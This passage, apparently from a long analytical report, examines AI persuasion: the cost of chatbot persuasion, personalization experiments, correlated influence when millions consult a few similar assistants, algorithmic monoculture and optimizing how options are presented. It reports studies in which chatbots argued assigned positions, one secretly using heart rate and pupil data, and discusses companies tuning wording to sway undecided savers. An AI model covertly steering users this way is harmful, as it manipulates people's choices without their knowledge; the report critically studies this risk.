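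The breakdown of the chatbot's costs is more reliable. Of the $3.68, about 5 cents paid for the AI and the rest for someone's attention, so a free model would have cut the cost per persuaded voter by only a dollar, from $74 to $73. Attention also limits how many people a campaign can reach. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. These estimates may be upper bounds, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

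### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (September 2026) that experiments show AI can persuade people, but he calls this the "easy" part. He argues that panic is premature because getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives similar reasons for thinking that people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, including how hard it is to reach the intended audience.

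Simon's objection also bears on a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, which suggests that AI conversation is more effective than political advertising. In the study, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was largest among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of conversation (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

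Vargiu and Nai point out that this is more than the average effect of political advertising, which they put at less than one percentage point of vote choice. But the figures for ads come from earlier research, and a point on a scale of support is not the same as a percentage point of votes. The participants had also agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas people in an election can ignore it and hear from many other sources, as Vargiu and Nai note. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos directly and found no advantage for the chatbots.

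It is also unclear how much conversation itself adds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But Simon reports that in a study of 19 models, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages.

Simon's objection is strong when a campaign has to find its own audience. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the ad offering payment had a real conversation, so a chatbot would need to be more than 100 times as persuasive as a video ad to have the same effect per person invited. AI's advantage over expert humans in the 2026 experiments was nowhere near that large. According to the paper on those experiments, messages also differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person, so exposure can matter more than skill.

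### When people come to the assistant

Someone who asks an assistant to choose between Plan A and Plan B has already given it their attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT, Gemini and four other chatbot services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that millions of people use chatbots to find or create election information.

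If nobody has to pay for these users' attention, the cost of a conversation in Chen and colleagues' figures falls from $3.68 to 5 cents, and the cost of a persuaded voter from $74 to $1. The $1 estimate is rough. It assumes that the conversation works as well on someone who came to ask about a recipe as on a paid participant who had agreed to discuss immigration, and a user who felt pushed might leave. The company also had to pay to build an assistant that people want to use, but it has already spent that money, and steering one more conversation adds almost nothing to the cost.

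This cheap attention is available only to the company that runs the assistant and anyone it gives access to. A campaign or a bank without that access still has to buy ads. Because attention is scarce, whoever already has the audience has an advantage. The researchers who ran the 2026 experiments also worry that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But they think cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

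Simon's other point, that views are hard to shift, also applies less here. It holds for voters with a settled opinion on immigration, but the saver has no prior preference between the plans. The 2026 experiments offer a little support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The Canadian adviser study is better evidence, although it involved no AI, because advisers had a large effect on clients who had come to them for help. Lack of attention never protected people much against an adviser, and an assistant can be in the same position with millions of people at once.

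There are also reasons to expect less influence when people bring their own questions. They choose the subject and can stop reading, and few savers want 37 facts about fixed rates. The AI's main advantage over experts may therefore matter little when someone wants a short answer, though a short recommendation can be enough for a person with no view of their own. In these experiments, researchers or debaters chose the topic and the AI's side before each conversation, so nobody came with their own question. The results show how well AI can argue when told to, but they are much weaker evidence of how far its everyday advice moves people who seek it out.

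The effect of repeated conversations is also unknown. An effect that shrinks to 1.9 points after several months is small, but a person who consults an assistant every week may renew it before it fades. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, and the 2026 team lists repeated conversations as a question for future research. If the effects add up, a series of mild recommendations could influence someone more than one long argument, but if later conversations only restore what the user has forgotten, the influence would level off.

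Scale mainly weakens the limits that scarce time and money place on persuasion. A salesperson with a free afternoon will probably spend it on an undecided customer with a large balance rather than someone with $200 to save. An assistant has no such reason to leave the smaller saver alone. Listeners' time is still scarce, which protects them from campaigns that have to buy their attention, but offers little protection when they start the conversation themselves.

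## Personalization: what knowing the individual adds

An AI assistant could cheaply talk with every saver in a country and tell them all the same thing. The case for personalization is that tailoring the message to each saver would work better. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024, with conflicting results.

### What an assistant can fit to a person

An assistant can vary the option it shows, the argument it gives, its tone and its timing.

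Varying the option means choosing which plans a saver hears about. An assistant with access to customers' balances might mention only Plan A to one saver and offer Plan C to a richer one. The most useful data for this are records of behavior, such as searches, purchases and clicks. An assistant can also tailor what information it leaves out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that learns a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows them less material that contradicts that view.

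The assistant can also recommend the same plan to everyone but give each person different reasons. It might tell a nurse close to retirement that Plan A's rate can't fall, and tell a 25-year-old that the lock-up will stop them spending the money. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of trust in chatbots, calls this contextualization and distinguishes it from matching content to a user's history. In June 2026 OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), OpenAI's announcement showed two answers to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one used the person's salary and location to make the case.

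Systems that adapt their tone to a person usually rely on a personality test. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, a model talking to an extravert used exclamation marks and emojis. An assistant could choose its timing using signals it receives during the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses people's skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when to offer them help with a survey. A seller could use the same signals to bring up Plan A just as a saver starts to waver, though none of the experiments below tested timing as a means of persuasion.

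### The salesperson's version

A good salesperson adjusts all of these by looking and listening. She notices worn shoes, asks what the money is for, and drops an argument when the customer's face falls. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), says tailoring goes back at least to Aristotle. He thinks AI adds the chance to treat each person like "an individual seller with all the information possible".

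The salesperson has much less information than that, because she knows almost nothing about most customers before they walk in and forgets most of them after they leave. Advisers with a few long-standing clients know them well but may not use what they know, as the Canadian portfolios suggested.

An assistant with memory could start each conversation with everything the user has told it before, but in practice its memory can be poor. In *PAIR* (2026), a trial of a conversational companion, twelve participants reported that it forgot things. One had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day, and another found that it treated an event from three days before as current. Participants still felt that it was getting to know them (5.4 out of 7), although it did not reliably get better at judging how good or bad they felt. Developers may fix such faults, but for now it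 is too simple to contrast a forgetful human with an AI that remembers everything.

### Tailoring to a label

The experiment that did most to suggest a large effect of personalization used short written debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants argue an assigned side of a question, such as whether schools should require uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

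Compared with a human opponent without the data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%. GPT-4 without the data raised them by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but neither difference was statistically significant. So the six facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage. These debaters were ordinary participants with a few minutes to type, and a professional seller might have done better.

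The published paper also claimed that GPT-4 did better with the data than without it, the comparison that isolates the effect of personalization. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim in September because of a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. A gain of 48.7% would matter, but the study was too small to confirm or exclude it. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed amateur humans remains.

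Other studies compared tailored and untailored AI messages and found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024) gave GPT-4 participants' details during the study and had it write each person a political message. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than untailored ones. Argyle and colleagues found the same for messages customized to the reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the gains from personalization were small compared with those from larger models and further training.

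Tailoring to groups might add so little because it helps only when the best argument differs from person to person. Suppose one argument for Plan A moves young savers by 6 points and older savers by 5, while another moves them by 3 and 4. The first is better for both groups, so knowing a saver's age doesn't help in choosing between them. Now suppose the second argument moves older savers by 7, and they make up half the audience. Giving everyone the first argument produces an average shift of 5.5 points, while giving each group its best argument produces 6.5. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that in politics the best argument seldom differs enough for tailoring to help, since targeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message for everyone.

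The evidence on whether personalization increases donations is mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed each person six short posts asking for money for cancer charities. People and GPT-4.5 each wrote some generic posts, some tailored to the reader's group and some tailored to a different group. Participants could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. In the first study, with 658 people, posts tailored to the reader's group raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, the tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

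The AI's posts were the same in both studies, so better AI writing can't explain the change. Caffier and colleagues had replaced the first study's academically trained human writers with members of the public writing for "someone like you". The new writers' posts may have suited their readers better, but the statistics do not show that tailoring helped human posts more than AI ones, and the difference between the studies may be due to chance. Tailoring could also do harm. Readers rated AI posts written for the wrong group as less persuasive than generic ones, but there was no detectable loss for mismatched human posts, probably because the AI's tailoring was more obvious.

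El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested personalization outside the laboratory in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* Three models wrote ads for newspaper articles, aimed at women, men, young adults or older adults, and the researchers ran the best ads for one article on Meta's platforms in Britain. Some ads changed the tone, some added themes that the model associated with the group, and some stressed parts of the article likely to appeal to it. None drew significantly more likes, comments, shares or saves than an ad for everyone, and some drew fewer. Meta's testing tool keeps choosing which users see each ad, so the result reflects the platform's decisions as well as the wording, though an advertiser would face the same conditions.

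The evidence more favorable to personalization comes mostly from studies that tailor messages to personality and ask people what they think of the result. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT messages matched to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones, judged by ratings and by what people said they would pay or give. Such answers can differ from how people behave. Older adults surveyed by El Fraihi and colleagues thought people their age would prefer the one type of ad that had significantly reduced engagement in that group. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a case in which simulated users predicted that a personalized chatbot would make people behave more sustainably, but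 real users showed no such change.

### Tailoring to a situation

Rahman and colleagues ran the experiment most like asking an assistant about savings plans. They chose three drug companies that could defensibly be ranked in several ways, and gave 240 Americans with some investing experience the companies' real figures under false names, along with a case for and against each. Participants ranked the companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and ranked them again.

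The model argued for a ranking assigned by the software and took every participant through the same six steps with the same evidence. For half the participants, it also had to connect every reply to a fact about their life, such as their work, age, household or income, and to the values they had reported in a questionnaire. Independently of this, half of all participants got a model that matched its style to their personality.

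Connecting the argument to people's lives raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved them about half a point closer to the model's ranking, on a scale where the largest possible disagreement was 4. Matching their style raised the share who changed from 40.8% to 53.3%, but that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The model could persuade without either technique, since 26.7% of the people who got neither changed their ranking.

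This is good evidence that tailoring can matter, but it has limits. Tailored arguments changed how participants ranked three close options, but when participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each stock, those arguments moved them no further toward the model's ranking than untailored ones did. Participants were also not spending their own money. Unlike the donation experiments, the study had no group who heard false facts about themselves, so it is hard to know whether the facts made the argument more relevant or simply held people's attention because they were personal.

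### Why the results conflict

| Study | Facts the AI used | What people received | Gain over an untailored AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | A ten-minute written debate | 48.7% higher odds of agreeing, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic details | One political message | None detected |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Charity posts of up to 280 characters | None in one study; 2.6 points more of a 10-cent bonus in the other, for human and AI posts together |
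| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age or gender | An ad on Meta's platforms | None detected; some ads did worse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, circumstances and values | A conversation about three stocks | 24 points more people changed their ranking |

Some of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The 81.2% figure for debates compares AI with humans, while most of the results showing little or no benefit from personalization compare AI that has personal information with AI that doesn't. On the second comparison, Salvi and colleagues' estimate is smaller and uncertain, and it no longer contradicts the studies that found no effect.

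The decisions also differ, because people debating school uniforms or immigration often have a prior preference, while the drug stocks were close enough that many participants must have formed one on the spot. A person who is nearly indifferent between two options needs only a small push. This would also explain why tailoring changed how people ranked the stocks without changing how much they wanted them.

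How the AI used the personal facts probably matters most. A label such as "older, right-leaning and religious" lets a writer make only a guess about a group, which may be wrong for the individual reader. According to Kellogg Insight, Teeny also thinks demographic information may be too broad to be very useful. Rahman and colleagues' model had demographic facts too, but it had to explain in each reply how one of them related to the choice, and it was also given what participants had said they valued.

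The evidence therefore only moderately favors tailoring to a person's own situation over a demographic label. It rests mainly on one experiment with 240 people, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of tailoring directly. Rahman and colleagues' participants also filled in a questionnaire instead of describing their lives in their own words. An assistant that has read months of someone's messages might do better, or it might misuse what it remembers, as the companion in *PAIR* did. The null results are not conclusive either. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their result may be a lower bound, since they tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

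### Good advice is personalized too

A clerk who recommends locking up savings for five years should first ask whether the saver needs the money next spring. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health materials changed readers' health behavior more when the text was tailored to them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* argues that there is "little inherent process harm in personalisation" and that the greater concern is persuaders who exploit weaknesses, for example by frightening an anxious person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions, those whose chatbot drew on a survey or on its memory of them reported no more regret about their decisions than a control group. That is mildly reassuring, although people who do not notice that a chatbot has steered them have little reason to regret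 it.

Personalization alone therefore cannot be what is wrong with AI influence. It matters more whether the facts about a person affect the recommendation or only the sales pitch. In the stock experiment they affected only the pitch, because the software assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of who the participant was. The model then looked for reasons in the participant's life to support that ranking. A good adviser who learned the same facts would sometimes change the recommendation.

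### Who can read whom

The participants in that experiment had trouble telling the difference. Those who heard tailored arguments felt more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 on a 7-point scale), but they rated the AI about the same as the others did on quality, correctness, trustworthiness and whether they would use it again.

People may notice even less when the AI uses signals they do not know they are giving. Wei and colleagues had 24 people talk in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the data. After the disclosure, the gap was 0.33 points, but the disclosure always came halfway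 through, so fatigue or practice may explain some of the drop. Across the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without. The study is small, and it does not separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions.

A customer in a shop can read the salesperson too. He can see her badge, tell that she is in a hurry, and notice when she switches arguments. The saver who talks to an assistant sees only the finished answer, and cannot tell which facts about him shaped it or what the assistant would have told someone else. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly argues that what medical chatbots leave out, and the objectives they serve, are harder to inspect than the order of search results.

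People discount advice when they can see what the adviser wants. Personalization mainly weakens this check on influence, because customers can no longer judge the adviser as well as the adviser can judge them.

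## One source advising millions of people

Human advisers' mistakes partly cancel out when some lean one way and some the other. If most savers ask the same AI assistant, few other advisers offset its bias, and even a slight preference for fixed rates adds up across all of them. Burtell and Woodside worried about this kind of correlated influence.

### Why independent leanings cancel

Suppose a million people are undecided between the plans and would split evenly without advice. A thousand human advisers each talk to a different thousand of them. Each adviser prefers one plan and raises the share of their clients who choose it from 50% to 60%. If the advisers' preferences are independent, like coin tosses, about half the advisers favor each plan, and their effects nearly cancel.

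How nearly depends on the variance of the average push, which measures how far that average tends to land from zero:

variance = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

N is the number of advisers, s is the size of a typical leaning, and r is the correlation between any two advisers' leanings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone always leans the same way. The formula comes from averaging the N pushes. The variance of their sum consists of N variances of s² each and N(N − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by N² and rearranging gives the expression above, and its square root is the typical net shift.

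| Who advises the million people | r | Typical net shift | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 0 | 0.3 pp | 3,200 |
| 1,000 advisers who partly lean alike | 0.3 | 5.5 pp | 55,000 |
| One assistant | (only one source) | 10 pp | 100,000 |

In all three rows, advice changes the choice of about 100,000 people, and no saver could tell which row they were in. But with independent advisers, roughly 50,000 move toward Plan A and 50,000 toward Plan B, while a single assistant moves them all toward the same plan.

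Whether that is worse depends on how much the total matters. If each leaning is equally likely to be right or wrong, savers are no worse off on average with the assistant, but its mistakes affect many people at once. If Plan A's provider fails, a deposit insurer may easily handle 3,200 extra claims but struggle with 100,000. A shift of 0.3 percentage points seldom decides an election, but a shift of 10 points usually would. People also learn less from each other about the alternatives when they all choose the same plan. But if Plan A is better, the assistant helps 100,000 people, while the independent advisers' good and bad advice largely offset each other.

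### Human influence is already correlated

The example is unfair to AI if it stops at the 0.3 pp row, because human advisers have never been independent. They take the same courses, read the same financial press, see the same national advertising and follow the same fashions, such as chasing past returns. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even that moderate amount has a large effect. Adding advisers shrinks the (1 − r)/N term but does not change r, so a million advisers with that correlation would still produce a net shift of about 5.5 pp.

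Compared with that, moving everyone to one assistant less than doubles the net shift, and could even reduce it. An assistant that leaned by only 5 percentage points, perhaps because its developers had trained it on better information than most clerks have, would shift 50,000 people, slightly fewer than the partly correlated advisers do.

An assistant that millions of people consult might combine a financial adviser's large s with a television commercial's high r, and there seem to be few commercial precedents for that. A commercial delivers one message to millions of people, so its influence is about as correlated as influence can be. The optimist can also point out that societies have lived with commercials for decades, but s is tiny for most of them, as Shapiro and colleagues' data showed. Financial advisers have a much larger s, but there are many of them and they partly disagree. It is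 not yet clear that assistants combine a large s with a high r, because the persuasion experiments provide little evidence about the s of everyday advice.

Commercials are also public, so a rival bank can watch one and answer it. The bank cannot listen in on a million private conversations between savers and an AI assistant, but it can ask the assistant the same questions savers do, and testing one model is easier than interviewing a thousand clerks.

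### How many assistants there are

No single assistant advises everyone, but the largest ones have very large audiences. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a monthly figure also counts people who open the app only once that month.

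People also use these products for more than writing and code. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI's product lead Adam Fry describes users moving into health and finance questions over the past year, and savings plans fall under finance. The headline comparison with Google is less useful because OpenAI has not explained how it calculated the figure.

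Estimates of market share differ sharply. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that count visits through a web browser. The Russian report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives figures from the marketing agency Graphite, which also used Similarweb data but included mobile apps. Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) counts daily app users in the United States, using data from another firm, Apptopia.

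| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | Net shift if assistants lean independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser visits worldwide, September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 2.3% | 6.3 pp |
| Browser and app visits worldwide, July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 8.2 pp |
| Daily app users in the US, January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.1% | not given | 15.2% | about 5.5 pp |

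Mobile apps probably account for much of the gap between the two worldwide estimates. In Graphite's earlier analysis, *Five Percent*, 83% of ChatGPT use takes place in mobile apps, which browser figures miss. Both estimates also count visits, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts far more than someone who asks Gemini one question about a pension.

The last column applies the formula to the savings example. When advisers have unequal audiences, the sum of their squared market shares replaces 1/N. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is 0.39 for browser visits, equivalent to a market of about two and a half equal rivals, and 0.67 with apps included, equivalent to about one and a half rivals.

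Competition helps, but less than the number of products suggests. Competition has been increasing, at least on the web. ChatGPT's share of browser visits was 71.8% in October 2025. That share then fell, even though ChatGPT's visits kept growing through 2026, because visits to Gemini and Claude grew much faster.

Even in a competitive market, a person may get advice from only one chatbot. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users were using at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% at the end of 2023. The other 80% used one, much as each Canadian client dealt mostly with one adviser. Chatbot users can still ask a friend or a bank, and opening a second app takes less effort than finding a second adviser.

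The shifts in the table also assume that rival assistants lean independently. If their leanings were correlated at 0.5, the figure for browser visits would rise from 6.3 pp to 8.3 pp. Hayek thought producers' influence was tolerable because it was uncoordinated, but AI companies can produce similar advice without coordinating if they train similar models on similar text.

### How alike the answers are

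Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give similar answers to questions that have many acceptable answers. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per question from each of more than 70 models. They then used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared these lists to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

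Each model's answers to the same question were very similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among its 50 answers was above 0.8. Models from different companies also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a slim iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of data, or that models may have learned from each other's output, but they could not establish the cause.

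These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would be anyway. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say that this only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity may come from answering the same question in the same house style. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the original scores imply. Neither study collected answers from people, who might be nearly as repetitive as a group.

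Schaeffer and colleagues got their most telling result without using similarity scores. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the river is an old human cliché, but models from three competing companies still gave largely the same answer when the possible metaphors were nearly unlimited.

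The two papers make a substantial correlation plausible but do not establish its size. Findings about metaphors may not carry over to financial advice, and similarity scores do not measure r, the correlation used in the formula. An answer recommending Plan A and one recommending Plan B might score as very similar if both compare the same rates in the same format. To estimate r for savings advice, researchers would have to put savers' questions to each assistant many times and record which plan it recommended.

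Answers vary even within one model, as defenders of AI assistants can point out, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made them more diverse. But random variation does little to reduce correlated influence. Suppose an assistant recommends Plan A in 60% of conversations and Plan B in 40%, at random, and everyone follows its advice. Two neighbors may well get opposite recommendations. Over a million conversations, however, the randomness typically changes the total by only about 500 people, and Plan A still gets about 100,000 more people than it would under an even split. Variation helps more when it follows differences between the savers, such as how soon each will need the money, because the assistant then doesn't favor the same plan for everyone.

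### When the assistant makes the choice

Similar answers matter only if they make people's choices similar. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI agent chooses for someone. They measured how much each person's choices differed from other people's and how varied each person's own choices were.

The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o chose between two pages 50 times for each user, without knowing that the user already followed both. A generic version knew nothing about the user, while a personalized version had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Both versions favored more popular pages, such as Eminem's over Edith Piaf's. The generic version made users' choices less distinctive by 0.21 standard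 deviations, and the personalized version by 0.08. But the personalized version narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21.

The effects are small, but the design resembles the savings example. Users liked both pages, so the agent was choosing between nearly equal options, and its choices all leaned toward what was already popular.

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 movies, books and podcasts, and agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose from the same lists. The generic agent's picks were far less distinctive than people's own, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalized agent, which had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, made picks that were more distinctive than the person's own by 0.74 standard deviations, so it increased the differences between people. But the items it picked for each person were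 more alike in content than that person's own picks, by 0.18 standard deviations, though they were spread about as evenly across genres.

Personalization can therefore weaken the correlation between people's choices, but only if it changes what the assistant recommends. An assistant that personalized only its arguments, as the model in the stock experiment did, would give each of a million people a different reason to choose Plan A, and the net shift would be as large as before.

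The second study also had a more reassuring result. Participants saw their lists either in random order or as sorted by ChatGPT, generically or for them personally, and the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. People choosing from 150 movies had their own tastes to guide them and were hard to steer by order alone. The saver has less protection, because they have no taste in savings plans and the assistant names one instead of listing 150. Matz and colleagues leave open how much of the effect remains when people take advice but decide for themselves, and they tested only OpenAI's models.

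Ordinary consumer products are also starting to let people delegate tasks to AI. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, are now part of the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan. They browse websites and, in the United States, can pay for purchases, though the user still confirms every payment.

### When everyone relies on the same judgment

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy every plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do worse even in normal times, though the usual view is that it does better then and worse only in a crisis.

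In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant left on its list. If the errors in these rankings meet two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does, but the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings.

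The problem is that if both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the applicant the algorithm ranked second, without any new evaluation. If that firm had made its own ranking, its top choice would usually still be available whenever the rankings disagreed, and a firm's top choice is better on average than its second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two jobs, which might do better to meet again and rank the remaining applicants again than to hire the next name on its first list.

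The loss can be very small. Suppose three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, one of the paper's standard models, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor. With factors of 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm, the firms put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but when both switch, their two hires are worth 4.47 in total on average, instead of 4.48. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a related hiring market can lose and reaches a less worrying conclusion, that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk".

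The hiring model doesn't fit savings plans very well either. Its result depends on firms competing for the same person, but a million savers can all buy Plan A. The model fits better where the options are scarce, such as rental apartments or places at a good school. If one assistant sends everyone to the same few apartments, most people will miss out, and the apartments it overlooked may stay empty.

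Philosophers writing about automated hiring and lending have made a moral argument that does not depend on total welfare. They begin with an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but they argue it does not wrong the applicants it excludes, because the employer does not owe it to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rules that exclude people by race or sex are wrong for other reasons. An applicant who fails the shoelace test can apply elsewhere.

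Now suppose that every employer uses software with the same quirk. An applicant rejected because of it has no other employer to turn to, and exclusion from most jobs in a field is a serious harm that requires justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, since it does not even help the employers. A sensible rule may also be unjustified if the harm is great enough. On this view, such systems are troubling more because they are uniform than because they are arbitrary. Breaking up a dominant vendor may not solve the problem, because competitors who train on the same public data can end up rejecting the same people.

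An assistant only advises savers and does not shut them out of Plan B, so the company that sells the plan is closer to the position of the rejected applicant. If one clerk never mentions the plan, the company loses a few customers, but if the dominant assistants never mention it because of some accident in their training text, the company could lose much of its market without anyone having decided that it should. Some savers are in a similar position, because a person with an irregular income might get poor advice from one assistant that misreads their situation, and then get the same poor advice from another.

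A careful saver might ask a second AI assistant for advice, but this does not help if both assistants learned the same mistake. Relying on one source, or on several similar ones, weakens two of the limits on ordinary influence. People hear fewer competing views, and the sources they do hear are more likely to make the same errors.

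## Optimizing how options are presented

An assistant may favor Plan A by accident, but a company could also deliberately optimize how the assistant presents the plans to sell more of Plan A.

### The loop

To optimize how it presents options, a company has a person or a program draft several versions, shows them to people, and measures an outcome, such as how many choose Plan A. It then keeps the version with the best result, or trains a model to write more like it, and repeats the process from there.

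In symbols, the company looks for the presentation p that makes the average of r(choice) as large as possible. The reward r is the number the company assigns to each outcome, say 1 if the saver takes Plan A and 0 if not. Let θ stand for how strongly the saver already favors Plan A over Plan B, with a negative θ for someone who favors B, and let e(p) be the push toward Plan A that comes from the presentation. The saver takes Plan A if

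θ + e(p) > 0

Suppose that no wording can push anyone by more than 1 unit. A saver whose prior preference θ is −3 will take Plan B however the assistant describes it, so the company gains nothing by rewording. If the saver has no prior preference, θ is 0 and the wording alone determines the choice. The company also learns only from people whose θ lies between −1 and 1, because nobody else's choice changes with the wording. If it tests on a mixed group, it will end up with wording that works on people without firm views, even if it never meant to target them.

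Much therefore depends on r. If the company rewarded versions whose readers were still happy with their plan five years later, the calculation would take the savers' own lives into account. But that feedback takes years to arrive, while sales figures arrive the same day, and it is not fully reliable if holding a plan changes what people like.

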